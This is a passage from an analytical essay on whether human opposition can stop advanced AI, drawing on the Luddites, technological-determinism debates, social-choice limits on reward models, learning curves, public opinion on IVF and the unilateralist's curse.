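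The Swing riots fit this pattern less neatly, because the state punished the rioters severely, yet they seem to have got much of what they wanted. A likely reason is that many farmers had little to gain from the machines. The radical journalist William Cobbett argued in 1831 that threshing machines weren't profitable, and that it was better to employ men at threshing than to leave them half-fed and doing useless work. Local taxpayers, including farmers, had to support unemployed labourers anyway. Some small farmers joined the first machine-breakers in Kent, because machines gave their larger competitors an advantage. A riot can be enough to make an owner give up a machine that barely benefits him. Mill owners stood to gain far more from their machines, and they had soldiers to protect them.

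### Who loses from advanced AI?

Most people who are paid to think could lose from advanced AI. This group is huge but, by Mokyr's criteria, badly organised. Accountants, programmers and translators work in different industries and countries, and many have never been on strike. Only about 6 per cent of American private-sector workers belonged to a union in 2024.

The winners are much easier to organise because they are a few companies and their investors, who expect enormous profits. In Olson's terms, AI companies are a small group with a lot at stake, like the 500 cloth finishers, but they have far more money.

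Organised workers have won some protections against AI and automation. American video-game performers struck from July 2024 until June 2025, mainly over AI. Their new contract requires companies to get their consent before making digital replicas of them, and lets them suspend that consent during a strike. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in February 2025 that limits port automation. They also had the support of Donald Trump, who wrote shortly before returning to the presidency that the savings from automation came nowhere near the harm to workers. But a year later he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that regulated AI. People worried about AI in general have no leverage equivalent to dockworkers' ability to close a port.

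In a lawsuit brought by authors, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. That September the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims over the pirated books. The sum was large for the authors, but Anthropic could afford it and continued to develop its models.

The performers and authors obtained consent and payment, but neither group stopped anyone from building more capable AI. Such deals resemble the wage agreements that some Luddites sought. They may also weaken opposition, because a performer who earns money from a digital replica has a reason to want companies to use it.

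A bargain covering everyone who might lose would be harder to make credible. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs, because they let society adopt productive machines without abandoning the people who lose. But advanced AI could leave workers unable to enforce a promise, because employers would no longer fear a strike. Acemoglu and Robinson's deposed rulers could not enforce promises either. Workers would still have some power through their votes in countries where elections decide who governs.

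Most governments have so far had little reason to expect to lose from AI. It could bring them tax revenue and military strength, and it might help an insecure ruler watch the population, whereas Nicholas I expected railways to help revolutionaries. That could change if mass unemployment made governments easier to remove, or if rulers came to believe that nobody would be able to control superintelligence. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, secure rulers adopt new technology because they expect to remain secure afterwards. A machine that might take power from *every* ruler would remove that assurance, so even the most entrenched government would have a selfish reason to block it, provided its leaders believed the danger was real.

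## The argument that whatever is possible and rewarding gets built

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that progress toward advanced AI would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it". He thought each advance in automation was so valuable to its owner that banning it "merely assures that someone else" will have it first. Vinge had more doubt about hardware than about politics. He allowed that the computers of the time might be ten billion times less powerful than a brain, in which case superhuman machines might never come.

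If every government is afraid, though, it is unclear who "someone else" would be. A company could defy its government only if it could build advanced AI cheaply enough to hide the work. A government might fear its rival more than it fears AI, but whether it builds AI would then depend largely on what the rival intends to do, which can change.

### Why technology might have a fixed course

People use "technological determinism" to mean either that technology determines what a society is like or that technology's own course is fixed. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner separated the two claims using Marx's idea that the hand-mill produced feudalism and the steam-mill capitalism. Even if that is right, it doesn't explain why the steam-mill came along when it did. The dispute over whether advanced AI will arrive is about technology's own course.

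In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) offers a careful version of this argument, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that if scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease", people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. In his view, neglecting a technology won't prevent it forever, because instruments and understanding improve in other fields until even a tiny effort is enough to develop it.

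The condition is about research in general. If governments banned only AI research, other people would go on making faster chips and studying the brain, and advanced AI would keep getting easier to build. But Bostrom also explains how the conjecture could be false. A capability might be possible in principle but stay out of reach however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though other research continued. Opponents of advanced AI hope for this second outcome. If the conjecture is true, they won't get it, but Bostrom doesn't say when capabilities will arrive, in what order, or whether anyone will use them.

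In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies are free to choose their technologies, but they compete for wealth and military power. Those that reject useful technologies tend to fall behind, and then they copy their rivals or lose to them. Dafoe thought this could reconcile determinists with historians who see choice everywhere, because the two groups work at different scales. Up close, people argue and make decisions, but competition limits which of those decisions last over centuries and across many countries.

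Russia's turn to railways after the Crimean War fits this well. So does Japan, whose rulers tightly limited foreign contact for more than two centuries and began to modernise in earnest only after American warships arrived in 1853. But Japan also shows that a society can develop differently from others for centuries when no strong competitor puts pressure on it. The mechanism requires at least one serious rival to adopt the technology. If all of them hold back, none falls behind, so Dafoe's theory gives a reason to expect shared restraint to be fragile, but it doesn't show that such restraint is impossible.

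### The Mechanize essay

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the fullest recent statement of the argument. It argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides. All three writers have a stake in the argument because they run Mechanize, a company whose business is automating jobs, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for work there.

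They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water eventually reaches the bottom. Their evidence is that inventors often invent the same thing at the same time and that isolated societies develop similar technologies. They accept that people have restrained some technologies, but only where a substitute was available or the benefits were slow to arrive. They conclude that somebody will use AI to automate all work, because it offers quick and enormous benefits in almost every kind of work.

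### What simultaneous invention shows

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that one-off discoveries needed special explanation. Kelly (2010) gives the similar example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. Kelly reasons that if invention works this way, a rerun of history should produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

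These cases do show that an invention rarely depends on one person. If Hall had become a musician, Héroult would still have found the process that year. This supports Yudkowsky's point that AI research would survive the loss of any one laboratory leader.

But Hall and Héroult were both looking for a cheap way to make aluminium, and nobody was trying to stop them. Their story shows that when several capable people look for something, one of them will probably find it, but not that people have to look. A ban or a shortage of chips would affect all the would-be inventors at once, whereas one man's change of career affects only him. A list of simultaneous inventions also can't include anything that people could have invented but never tried to.

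Penicillin came close to being a case like that. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, and there was no anti-penicillin movement. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people tend to assume. A determinist can fairly reply that penicillin did arrive and that eleven years is not long, but the delay still counts against Barnett and colleagues' claim that invention follows *quickly* once the prerequisites are in place.

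Their example from AI is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, about two years after enough computing power became available. Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people had made some unusual choices to get there. Google published the design behind modern language models when it could have made more money by keeping it secret. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, with donors who didn't expect a return. Drago thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that figure, but the two-year gap plausibly reflects how much people wanted the model as well as how soon they could build it.

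### The Aztecs and the wheel

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated farms, street grids, money, tax officials and a professional army, although the Aztecs' ancestors had lived apart from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, so separate societies end up with the same one.

They include the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently, but it is a poor example for their argument. As Drago points out, people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but didn't build carts. The Maya even laid paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but still carried their goods on foot. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable animals to pull a cart, but Drago notes that people can push a wheelbarrow. So a society can know about an efficient device, have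 an obvious use for it and still not adopt it for centuries. As far as anyone knows, nobody opposed carts, so the case is evidence against inevitability but gives little support to the idea that opposition can stop a technology.

A determinist could say that we can learn little about modern societies from ancient ones. Heilbroner later took a similar view, arguing that capitalism creates an "economic force field" that makes the path of technology more predictable than it was in ancient China or Rome. This position is sensible, but anyone who takes it has to discard both the Aztecs' irrigation and the missing carts as evidence.

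In *No True Scotland*, Maas discusses Heilbroner's view and warns against dismissing societies that don't fit it as not proper civilisations. If only societies with roads, monuments and an army count as civilisations, it is no discovery that all civilisations have them. Ancient societies may also look more alike than they were, because stone buildings last longer than wooden ones. In the second century, builders near what is now Peshawar put up wooden towers at least 400 feet tall, but lightning eventually burned them down.

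### Can people choose to have a substitute?

Barnett and colleagues say it is easy to restrain a technology when something else does nearly the same job at nearly the same cost. Countries could turn away from nuclear power because they had coal and gas. Human cloning has no such substitute, but they think it would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage, so its absence so far proves little. Drago notices that the claim has now narrowed from technology in general to technologies that offer a decisive advantage.

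Drago also thinks the energy example works against them. For a long time, renewable energy couldn't compete with fossil fuels on price. Governments and investors who were worried about the climate paid for it anyway, and it became cheap as manufacturers produced more of it. A society that wants to do without something can sometimes pay for an alternative to be developed. (It may not then do without. The world still burns a great deal of coal.)

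For AI, Drago's alternatives are tools that help people work and specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which makes AI to assist individuals, so he also has a commercial interest. He expects helpful tools to improve quickly because they have more potential customers than systems that replace employees.

Barnett and colleagues give a good answer, using the example of cleaning. Somebody has to be in the room to use even the best vacuum cleaner, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Drago's case also rested partly on how unreliable AI agents were in 2025, and they have improved greatly since. He admits that people who lose their jobs will have less to spend on tools. Specialised systems might still provide much of what voters want from AI, such as new medicines, which could make a ban on advanced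 AI easier to accept. But these systems would not satisfy an army that wanted a machine able to do almost any intellectual work.

### Printing, machinery and encryption

Apart from nuclear weapons, Barnett and colleagues give three historical examples of governments that failed to control a powerful technology.

They say that Catholic monarchs tried to limit the printing press through licensing and censorship but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. This confuses stopping the press with stopping one of its effects. Most of these rulers wanted to control what printers published, and they used presses themselves. In Spain and Italy, where inquisitors also hunted heretics, Protestantism never gained much of a following. A better example for their argument is Francis I of France, who banned printing altogether in January 1535 and backed down within weeks. The Ottoman Empire fits their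 argument less well, since its first press for Turkish books in Arabic script published nothing until 1729, almost three centuries after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about how much of that delay was due to prohibition.

The British machinery case is stronger. Parliament began restricting exports of machinery in the eighteenth century, not the early nineteenth as the essay says, and kept some restrictions until 1843. It also tried to stop skilled workers from emigrating. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America having memorized the designs, and was soon spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island. The law failed to protect Britain's lead for long. One critic of the essay cited silk as a counterexample. China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries after the Silk Road opened, apparently by threatening to execute anyone who revealed the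 secret. So a valuable secret can last a very long time, or at least it could when few people travelled between China and Europe.

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. It also promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given officials a way to listen to encrypted phone calls. Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years. That is about right for the Clipper Chip, which the government announced in 1993 and had given up on by 1996, but the main export limits lasted until 2000. The essay also mentions the prosecution of developers, but in the best-known case the government investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for about three years and never charged him. Still, the policy failed quickly by historical standards.

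In all three cases, the governments wanted the technology for themselves. Britain was full of textile machines, and American officials used encryption every day. Their failures are good evidence that it is hard to keep a useful technology from other people, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a government would prefer nobody to have it.

Encryption was also unusually easy to copy, and people could run PGP on an ordinary computer. Barnett and colleagues consider how much people gain from a technology and whether it has a substitute, but they say little about how hard it is to get the ingredients. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* shows why this matters by imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A ban would then fail even with overwhelming public support, because the secret would leak or somebody abroad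 would rediscover it. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Training the most capable AI models likewise takes huge numbers of chips that few firms can make, although a finished model is as easy to copy as any other software.

Barnett and colleagues also chose their examples from among the failures. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down for safety or ethical reasons. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for instance, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace's list is a selection too, and most of its items are delays, but it shows that a large benefit doesn't always override objections.

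### Delay without a deadline

A determinist can call a ban a delay whether it lasts thirty years or three hundred. Barnett and colleagues think one generation is too short to tell us much about cloning, but they don't say how long would be enough, so no amount of successful restraint could prove them wrong. Vinge's prediction is easier to test, because he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

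Two of the essay's critics disagreed about what the history of movable type shows. Chinese printers had it centuries before Gutenberg, but it was less useful to them because Chinese has thousands of characters. One critic took this as evidence that the same invention can lead to very different histories. The other replied that China and Europe both ended up with digital type, so their paths converged. That's true, but this kind of reply seems able to explain almost any history.

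Drago also complains that determinists can dismiss any technology people never developed by saying it can't have been decisively important. This would be a serious flaw if nobody could judge importance in advance, but people often can, at least roughly. Companies and governments are already betting vast sums on advanced AI, so determinists could test their view by predicting that somebody will build it by a given year, even if several governments forbid it.

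Grace suspects that people who worry about AI make a related mistake, treating a temporary delay as no delay at all. Mechanize's own recruitment suggests that timing matters. Drago thinks it is inconsistent to recruit people for something inevitable, and compares the company's founders to Marx, who believed revolution was a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start one. This isn't quite fair, since Barnett and colleagues say that people can still choose whether to hasten automation. But if a few more engineers can speed up automation enough to matter, opponents can presumably also cause a meaningful delay.

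The founders' business interests have also drawn suspicion. The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* describes inevitability as one of the most common claims of people who promote new technologies for a living. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit suspected that people who had staked their careers on automation would work hard not to see any alternative. Someone else in the same discussion thought the founders had held these views well before they started the company, and a motive for holding the views wouldn't make them false in any case.

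Kulveit's better objection is that the essay assumes people will always coordinate as badly as they do now. He sees a trend towards humanity acting more deliberately, and thinks a civilisation that could make plans could also choose its technologies. A critic answered that such a change might take 100 to 500 years, while AI will cause problems within 10 to 50, and asked what technology was supposed to speed up coordination. Those numbers are guesses, but Kulveit's objection does depend on coordination improving faster than AI.

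### When rivals are afraid of the same thing

These arguments rely mainly on competition. Grace uses simple games to show that the effect of competition depends on how dangerous the competitors think the technology is.

In a simple example, two rivals each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit. If only one of them builds, the builder takes ten units from the other. If either builds, there is also some chance of a disaster in which both lose ten units and neither takes anything. The table shows one player's average result.

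| Chance of disaster | Build while rival holds back | Both hold back | Both build | Hold back while rival builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | 0 | −1 | −10 | Always build |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Do what the rival does |
| 100% | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 | Never build |

If there is no risk of disaster, this is an ordinary arms race. If disaster is certain, neither player has a reason to build, so they don't need a treaty to hold back. Grace observes that people all over the world avoid eating sand for much the same reason. If disaster is possible but not certain, both players do best if both hold back, but each will build if they expect the other to.

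Grace made up these numbers, and the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. Suppose a disaster meant a loss of 1,000 units. If its rival was holding back, a player should then hold back too if the chance of disaster was more than about 1 per cent. If the rival was already building, the player should build too unless the chance was above 90 per cent, because holding back would not prevent the disaster. Greater danger therefore makes mutual restraint much more attractive but gives neither side a reason to stop first.

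This is a problem for Vinge's claim that governments in deadly fear of AI would keep developing it. They might keep going if they distrusted one another, but they would all have good reason to look for a way to stop. That still depends on every capable government believing in the danger.

### A narrower prediction

Humanity has some control over technology, but a limited version of this argument is hard to dismiss. Somebody will probably build a technology within a few decades of its becoming feasible if three conditions hold. First, several rivals can get what they need to build it without anyone else's permission. Second, each expects a large advantage from it soon, and no substitute would do nearly as well. Third, at least one of them thinks it can build the technology without destroying itself, or expects a rival to go ahead anyway. Under these conditions, opponents who win in only one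 country will mainly affect who builds it.

This version could be wrong, since a technology might meet all these conditions and still not exist fifty years later. Advanced AI clearly promises a large advantage, and nothing else seems likely to do nearly the same job. It is less clear that every serious competitor could get enough chips if others tried to stop them, or that they would all keep believing they could survive what they built.

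## How disagreement affects what is technically feasible

Disagreement can make advanced AI less feasible by leading people to deprive engineers of money and experience. Some people believe that it makes advanced AI impossible. The simplest argument for this is that people hold incompatible values, so no machine could serve them all, so nobody can build advanced AI. The first step is true and the second is mostly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

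### Three groups and three designs

Suppose a country wants a single advanced AI system and has three designs to choose from. Design A obeys its owner, design B obeys the government, and design C follows a fixed moral code whoever objects. The public is divided like this:

| Share of the public | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A (owner) | B (government) | C (moral code) |
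| 35% | B (government) | C (moral code) | A (owner) |
| 25% | C (moral code) | A (owner) | B (government) |

Each group's ranking is consistent. The smallest group, for instance, trusts the moral code most and the government least. But the majority's preferences form a circle: A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied such votes. If the country votes on two designs and then pits the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting chooses the result.

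The cycle prevents majority voting from identifying the design the public wants, but it doesn't affect whether engineers can build any of the designs. A group with enough money and chips could build its favourite without a vote, just as the United States built a hydrogen bomb that many of its leading scientists had opposed.

If the third option is no advanced AI instead of design C, the votes come out the same, but the smallest group is in a much worse position. Each of the other groups can get its first choice by building it, while this group gets its first choice only if both of the others choose not to build theirs. The 60 per cent who prefer no advanced AI to design A can't rely on their majority unless someone enforces its preference.

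In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. He considered rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for society, where people may rank the options in any order. Such a rule should meet three conditions. If everyone prefers X to Y, society should too. Society's ranking of X and Y should depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person's ranking should always prevail. Arrow showed that no rule can meet all three conditions.

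The theorem shows that every method of combining people's rankings has some serious flaw, but it doesn't prove that aligning AI with human values is impossible. It is about voting rules, and a developer doesn't have to use a good one. If the third demand is dropped, letting one person decide meets the other two. A company that builds the AI it wants, whatever everyone else thinks, is doing something close to that.

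### How developers handle disagreement

AI companies already combine conflicting preferences when they train chatbots. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers they prefer. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring answers, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a "hidden ballot", because the training process settles disagreements between the people comparing answers, even if nobody deliberately chose a voting rule.

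Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each answer any score, the method ranks answers as the Borda count does, by how often people prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative. In the example above, B comes first with an average of 55 per cent, ahead of A with 52.5 and C with 42.5. Training would therefore favour B, although 65 per cent of people prefer A to B. If C were removed, A would win, so the ranking of A and B depends on a third option, contrary to Arrow's second demand. Adding a near-copy of B would also put A first, because A would then have two rivals that it beats easily. Halpern and colleagues treat near-copies as a practical problem, since chatbots can produce many versions of the same answer.

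The reward model also can't represent the disagreement accurately, because it gives each answer a single score, and such scores can't represent preferences that form a cycle. In the usual version, the predicted chance that someone prefers X to Y is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is X's score minus Y's. The scores that best fit the example imply that about 52 per cent of people prefer B to A, when only 35 per cent do.

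*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent a population's preferences only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. It also proves that with at least three people judging, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. The second result assumes that every ranking has some chance of occurring, and real opinions may be more orderly. Even if cycles are widespread, they haven't kept companies from building capable models such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose remarkable abilities the paper describes in its opening.

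One reason is that developers only have people compare a model's answers late in training, after it has already learned a great deal by predicting huge amounts of text. Some later training doesn't require agreement about values either. For example, a computer can check a mathematical proof even when people disagree about moral questions.

Researchers have also proposed fairer ways to deal with disagreement. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to vary its answers so that, on average, people would not prefer any other mixture. In the example, it would choose A 50 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent. Choosing at random might work well for poems, but few people would want a powerful machine to decide that way whether to obey its owner or the government. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that a single model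 can have the same expected impact as a random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Developers could also train different models for different groups, or adapt a model to each user, though Halpern and colleagues note that this risks reinforcing what users already believe.

Pairwise comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, so one comparison from each person can't distinguish a public that barely cares from one split between two passionate camps. Halpern and colleagues also describe cases in which a reward model ranks two answers the wrong way round even when *everyone* agrees which is better, because it has to score every answer with the same limited set of parameters. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) is part of a growing body of work on making reward model training satisfy basic voting principles.

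Disagreement thus doesn't make a capable system technically infeasible, even though it can rule out one that everyone endorses. It could still prevent capable AI indirectly, if someone with the power to stop development required universal endorsement first. For example, a law that permitted only AI aligned with everyone's values would amount to a ban, but the obstacle would be legal rather than technical, and would last only as long as someone enforced the law.

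### How opposition keeps a technology immature

Opponents can make a technology less feasible by reducing the knowledge and resources available to build it. If investors withdraw, engineers run fewer experiments, students choose other fields, and experienced staff retire without training successors. Lawsuits can make data expensive, and residents can refuse to have a factory or data centre nearby. Engineers also lose the practice they would have gained from each cancelled project.

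Practice matters because many products get cheaper in a fairly regular way. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes the usual pattern, in which cost falls by a constant fraction each time the total amount ever produced doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, a unit costs 0.8ⁿ times as much as the first one after *n* doublings:

| Doublings | Units produced so far | Cost per unit (first unit = 100) |
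|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 51 |
| 7 | 128 | 21 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |

If each doubling cuts a technology's cost by 20 per cent, a technology that opponents stop after three doublings costs about 4.8 times as much as it would have after ten. If each doubling cut the cost by only 10 per cent, it would cost about twice as much, and at 30 per cent it would cost about 12 times as much.

The high price can then keep away buyers who have no objection to the technology, so it may stay immature long after the protests end. Someone who looks only at the price might conclude that the technology was never any good, which is the kind of mistake Maas warned about. AI Impacts thinks this happened with nuclear reactors, and sees a similar trap in geoengineering, where people oppose experiments because nobody has shown that the technology is safe.

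The arithmetic probably overstates what opponents can achieve. Prices also fall because of general scientific progress, and a cheaper product sells more, so falling prices partly cause higher production. Engineers can also learn from other countries, and a country that stops after three doublings may still be able to buy from one that has reached ten.

### Does AI need wide use to improve?

AI Impacts was very uncertain about how much limits on using AI would slow the development of dangerous systems, since developers might make progress with little deployment. Testing is also hard to distinguish from deployment. Even if governments allowed only demonstrably safe systems, developers might learn enough from them to build dangerous ones.

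The learning curve doesn't fit software well. Another copy of a finished model costs almost nothing, so we can't infer much about the cost of building a better one from the number of copies in use. Developers need practice mainly in training large models and running the data centres that do it. Chips are more like ordinary products, but people buy them for many purposes. The graphics chips that made modern AI practical were originally for video games, so gamers would still have paid for better chips if opponents had kept every chatbot off the market.

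Wide use helps AI developers in at least two ways. Customers reveal faults that a company's own testers miss, and they bring in money. The money is probably harder to replace. A company can have its own staff use an unreleased model, but private investors won't pay for ever larger training runs if nobody is allowed to buy the results. A ban on selling advanced AI could slow its development considerably, unless a government paid for it, as governments already do for weapons that have no private customers.

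The timing of opposition also matters. AI Impacts doubted that a taboo among researchers would work as well against AI as against a new field, because AI already has a large body of research and many people have built careers on it. Cutting off funding now would stop further learning, but it would not return the field to an early stage. Some knowledge would fade as teams broke up, though published papers and existing models would preserve much of it.

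### When success changes opinion

People who objected to a technology can also come to accept it because it works. The standard example is in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb.

Robert Edwards, the British scientist who did most to develop IVF, met opposition long before it worked. According to *Robert Edwards* (Johnson, 2011), the director of the institute where he worked in the early 1960s banned research on human IVF there. Edwards later moved to Cambridge, and in 1969 he, the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe and the graduate student Barry Bavister published the first convincing evidence of human eggs being fertilised in the laboratory.

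In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Edwards and Steptoe. It regarded their plans as experiments on humans, with clear risks and few benefits, and one referee objected to Edwards' media appearances. Most British gynaecologists gave little thought to infertility when overpopulation seemed the greater problem. For the next seven years, Edwards and his assistant Jean Purdy made 12-hour round trips from Cambridge to a small laboratory in Oldham, near Manchester, where Steptoe worked.

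The refusal probably delayed IVF, but it couldn't prevent it, because a few determined people could do the work in a cottage hospital. Opposition may not explain every loss of funding, either. The Ford Foundation stopped funding Edwards in the 1970s after supporting him for years. The sociologist Bernard Barber, who had visited Edwards in 1973 to examine the ethics of the research for the foundation, said that its scientific advisers had simply found other work more promising. His statement appears in the HEW Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a collection of papers for the American health department. The United States had its own ban on federal funding for IVF research, and the department was still reviewing it in May 1979, according to Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979).

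By then IVF had worked. Lesley Brown gave birth to a healthy daughter, Louise, in Oldham on 25 July 1978.

In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans said that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Within two weeks of Louise Brown's birth, Gallup found that 60 per cent of Americans favoured the procedure and 27 per cent opposed it, while 53 per cent said they would use it themselves if they couldn't otherwise have a child. Kiefer's *Gallup Brain* concludes that the public's reaction was mostly favourable despite some vocal opposition.

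The two polls asked different questions, so opinion may have changed less than the results suggest. Someone could think in 1969 that IVF was against God's will and still want it to be available. In 1978, Gallup also reminded people that IVF would let a husband and wife have a child "when otherwise it would be impossible", while the only objection it mentioned was that some people thought IVF was "not natural".

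A Harris survey of 1,501 American women that same week found more hesitation. Among them, 52 per cent approved of the procedure and 24 per cent disapproved, while 85 per cent thought it should be available to married couples who couldn't otherwise have children. But 63 per cent wanted to prohibit it until further tests had shown whether it caused birth defects. Half opposed federal funding for the research, and 42 per cent favoured it. Gallup had told its readers that most Americans would approve of federal funding, though none of its published questions covered funding.

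The public may never have been as hostile as the usual story suggests. The Conversation argues that the negative reaction from anti-abortion groups and the sharp media attention in 1978 did not reflect general public opinion. The Center for Genetics and Society, writing during later arguments about cloning and "designer babies", recalls that people first reacted to Louise Brown's birth with joy, and says that some people are trying to rewrite the history. Without a poll from early 1978 that asked the same question as Gallup's, we can't tell how many people changed their minds because of the birth.

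The evidence that support grew afterwards is better. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that Australian support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 per cent in 1981 to 86 per cent in 2001. According to Baptist News Global, Gallup found in 2024 that 82 per cent of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable. British institutions were slower to accept IVF. Johnson says that the Medical Research Council and the government began to take it seriously only after the birth, and that Parliament took about another 11 years to approve it.

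As IVF succeeded, it also gained defenders with a personal stake in it. In 1978, almost nobody was receiving treatment that a ban would have ended. In February 2024, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos were legally children, and several clinics stopped treating patients. Within three weeks, the state legislature passed a law to protect patients and clinics from liability.

Opponents therefore have good reason to act before a technology works. People polled about advanced AI are judging something they have only imagined, and a system that cured their relatives might change many minds. But Louise Brown's birth reassured people partly because they had worried that IVF would cause birth defects, and she was healthy. A more capable AI would give people more to fear if they were worried that AI would take their jobs or escape human control.

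## How many must agree to stop AI, and how long a ban lasts

The number of people that opponents of AI have to win over depends on how much harm one hold-out can do alone. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted plans for dealing with dangerous technology by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs only one capable group. A majoritarian strategy needs most people, and works if the rest can do only limited harm. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone refuses.

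Yudkowsky thought local strategies were usually the most realistic, because raising a hundred million dollars is far easier than changing world politics. One good laboratory can speed up a desirable technology, but a majority must agree to slow a dangerous one. He wrote that giving up a technology altogether tends to require "an impossible unanimous strategy".

He now campaigns for a worldwide ban, which resembles the strategy he called impossible but needs fewer states to agree, because the treaty's members would enforce it. A few powerful states don't need everyone else's consent if they can find every project and shut it down. Whether they can do this depends on how many builders there are, what the builders need from other people, and how easily they can hide.

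### Twenty builders or twenty suppliers

Suppose twenty groups can build advanced AI, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of going ahead. The chance that all twenty hold back is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one builds it, even though any given group is very unlikely to.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gave this problem its name. In one example, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it and one decides in favour, so the planet cools. In the paper's model, each party estimates a project's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project's true value is one standard deviation of those errors below zero, a single party will wrongly approve it 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one party goes ahead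 is about 50 per cent with four parties and 97 per cent with twenty.

All the parties in this model want what is best for everyone and differ only in their estimates. So even without a conflict of interest, disagreement makes it more likely that somebody will build a disputed technology where one party can act alone. People expect the opposite when they say that humanity won't get advanced AI because it will never agree on it.

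The odds reverse when builders depend on other people. If a builder needs twenty irreplaceable suppliers, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the project has only a 36 per cent chance of going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses.

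| Number of parties | Chance that somebody builds, if each builder has a 5% chance of going ahead | Chance that a project goes ahead, if each supplier has a 5% chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 23% | 77% |
| 20 | 64% | 36% |
| 50 | 92% | 8% |

The same arithmetic can apply to a ban. If a treaty takes effect only once every signatory has ratified it, any one of them can block it. If twenty governments were each 95 per cent likely to ratify a treaty against AI, it would still probably not come into force.

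These figures assume that each party decides independently, which is unrealistic. Twenty builders who read the same alarming research might all stop together, or one builder's decision to start might frighten the rest into joining. The figures also assume that each party decides only once. If every builder had a 5 per cent chance of going ahead each year, the chance that all twenty would hold back for ten years would be less than 1 in 28,000.

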